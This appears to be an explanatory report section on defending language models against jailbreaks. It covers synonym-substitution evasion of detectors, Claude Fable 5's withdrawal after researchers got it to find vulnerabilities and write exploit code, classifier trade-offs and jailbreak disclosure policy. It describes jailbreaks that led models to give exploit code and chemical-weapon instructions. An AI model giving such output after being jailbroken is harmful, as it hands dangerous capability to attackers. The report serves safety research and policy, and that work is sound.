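A detector depends less on exact wording if it stores descriptions of attack techniques as well as example prompts. Chang and colleagues replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms to make them less like the stored prompts. Of these, 16.1% got past the comparison with stored prompts, but only 3.3% also got past the check against summaries of known techniques. But the combined input check took an average of 6.8 seconds, a long wait for a chatbot user.

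### The Fable 5 classifier

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a single reported technique led to the withdrawal of a leading commercial model in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

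The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block this behaviour. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases may yield information too vague to help an attacker. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The news report *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes both statements to the company.

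The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic repaired the weakness Amazon reported, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts it tested or how much they varied. A classifier could block nearly every prompt worded like those in the report and still miss the same technique in another form. The figure also does not cover other techniques, which an attacker could switch to. Even a 1% failure rate would leave an opening for an attacker who keeps trying.

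The block rate also doesn't measure the effect on other users. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure. Harmless coding requests probably far outnumber attempts to use the reported technique, so even a small increase in the false-positive rate could add more false alarms than blocked attacks. Anthropic added the new classifier to filters that Understanding AI had already judged almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

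Anthropic's tests suggest that the block did little to limit what an attacker could obtain. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of several weaker models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit. The stronger argument for the classifier is that the technique, or a variation on it, might have got Fable 5 to do something that weaker models could not.

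Anthropic says its safeguards account for such failures. It sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak exposes only behaviour within that band. The company classes the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, and said nobody had yet found a universal one. This margin is a reasonable precaution for dangerous capabilities, but it means knowingly blocking requests that are mostly harmless.

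Updates can also make filters less strict. In August, Anthropic said it wanted to widen access to Fable 5 for biology by improving its classifiers and giving trusted users special access.

### The dispute over disclosure

Outside researchers can help only if they have somewhere to report the attacks they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have nowhere to report them. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models.

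They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

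Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for these problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on the feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The GuardrailAgent results support this claim for attacks built from templates, but much less for attacks that a model keeps rewriting. Developers need to know about a problem even if fixing it fully takes years, and Google's forms have no place to describe the method behind a harmful answer.

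Almost nobody in this dispute wants researchers to post working jailbreaks before developers can respond. Maple and colleagues don't publish their attack prompts, partly because of the risk of misuse.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object mainly to secrecy agreements with no end date. A researcher who signs one can't warn the public that a weakness existed, and may not be free to tell another developer whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe way to report the most dangerous findings. They may also face legal risk, because testing for harmful answers can break a developer's terms of use and the usual protections for security research may not apply. Some capable testers may therefore stay away, while others publish on social media.

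Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a developer can be more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay for reports and covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure after Fable 5 was withdrawn explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does.

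Developers also grade the jailbreaks reported to them, and they have an incentive to call them minor. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a common scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The score depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon findings, that technique would probably have scored 0, although it led the government to restrict the model.

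Counting how easily attackers can find a technique makes sense as a measure of risk, but it could give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. A technique gets full points on that part of the scale if it is already public and none if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, so publishing could get a faster response if developers fix high-scoring jailbreaks first.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited embargo, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. Governments and other affected developers could learn of the work sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and coordinate repairs, much as the CERT Coordination Center has done for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into that centre's existing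 process. The tool's usefulness will depend on whether developers take part.

A time-limited embargo on publishing a jailbreak seems better than permanent silence, but the disclosure rules used for software flaws fit jailbreaks imperfectly. A software patch often removes a specific flaw, while a new classifier may block one form of a jailbreak and leave others working. Developers also can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Researchers and companies could therefore argue indefinitely about whether a jailbreak is fixed. A deadline of a few months would settle when researchers may publish, even if some variants still work by then.
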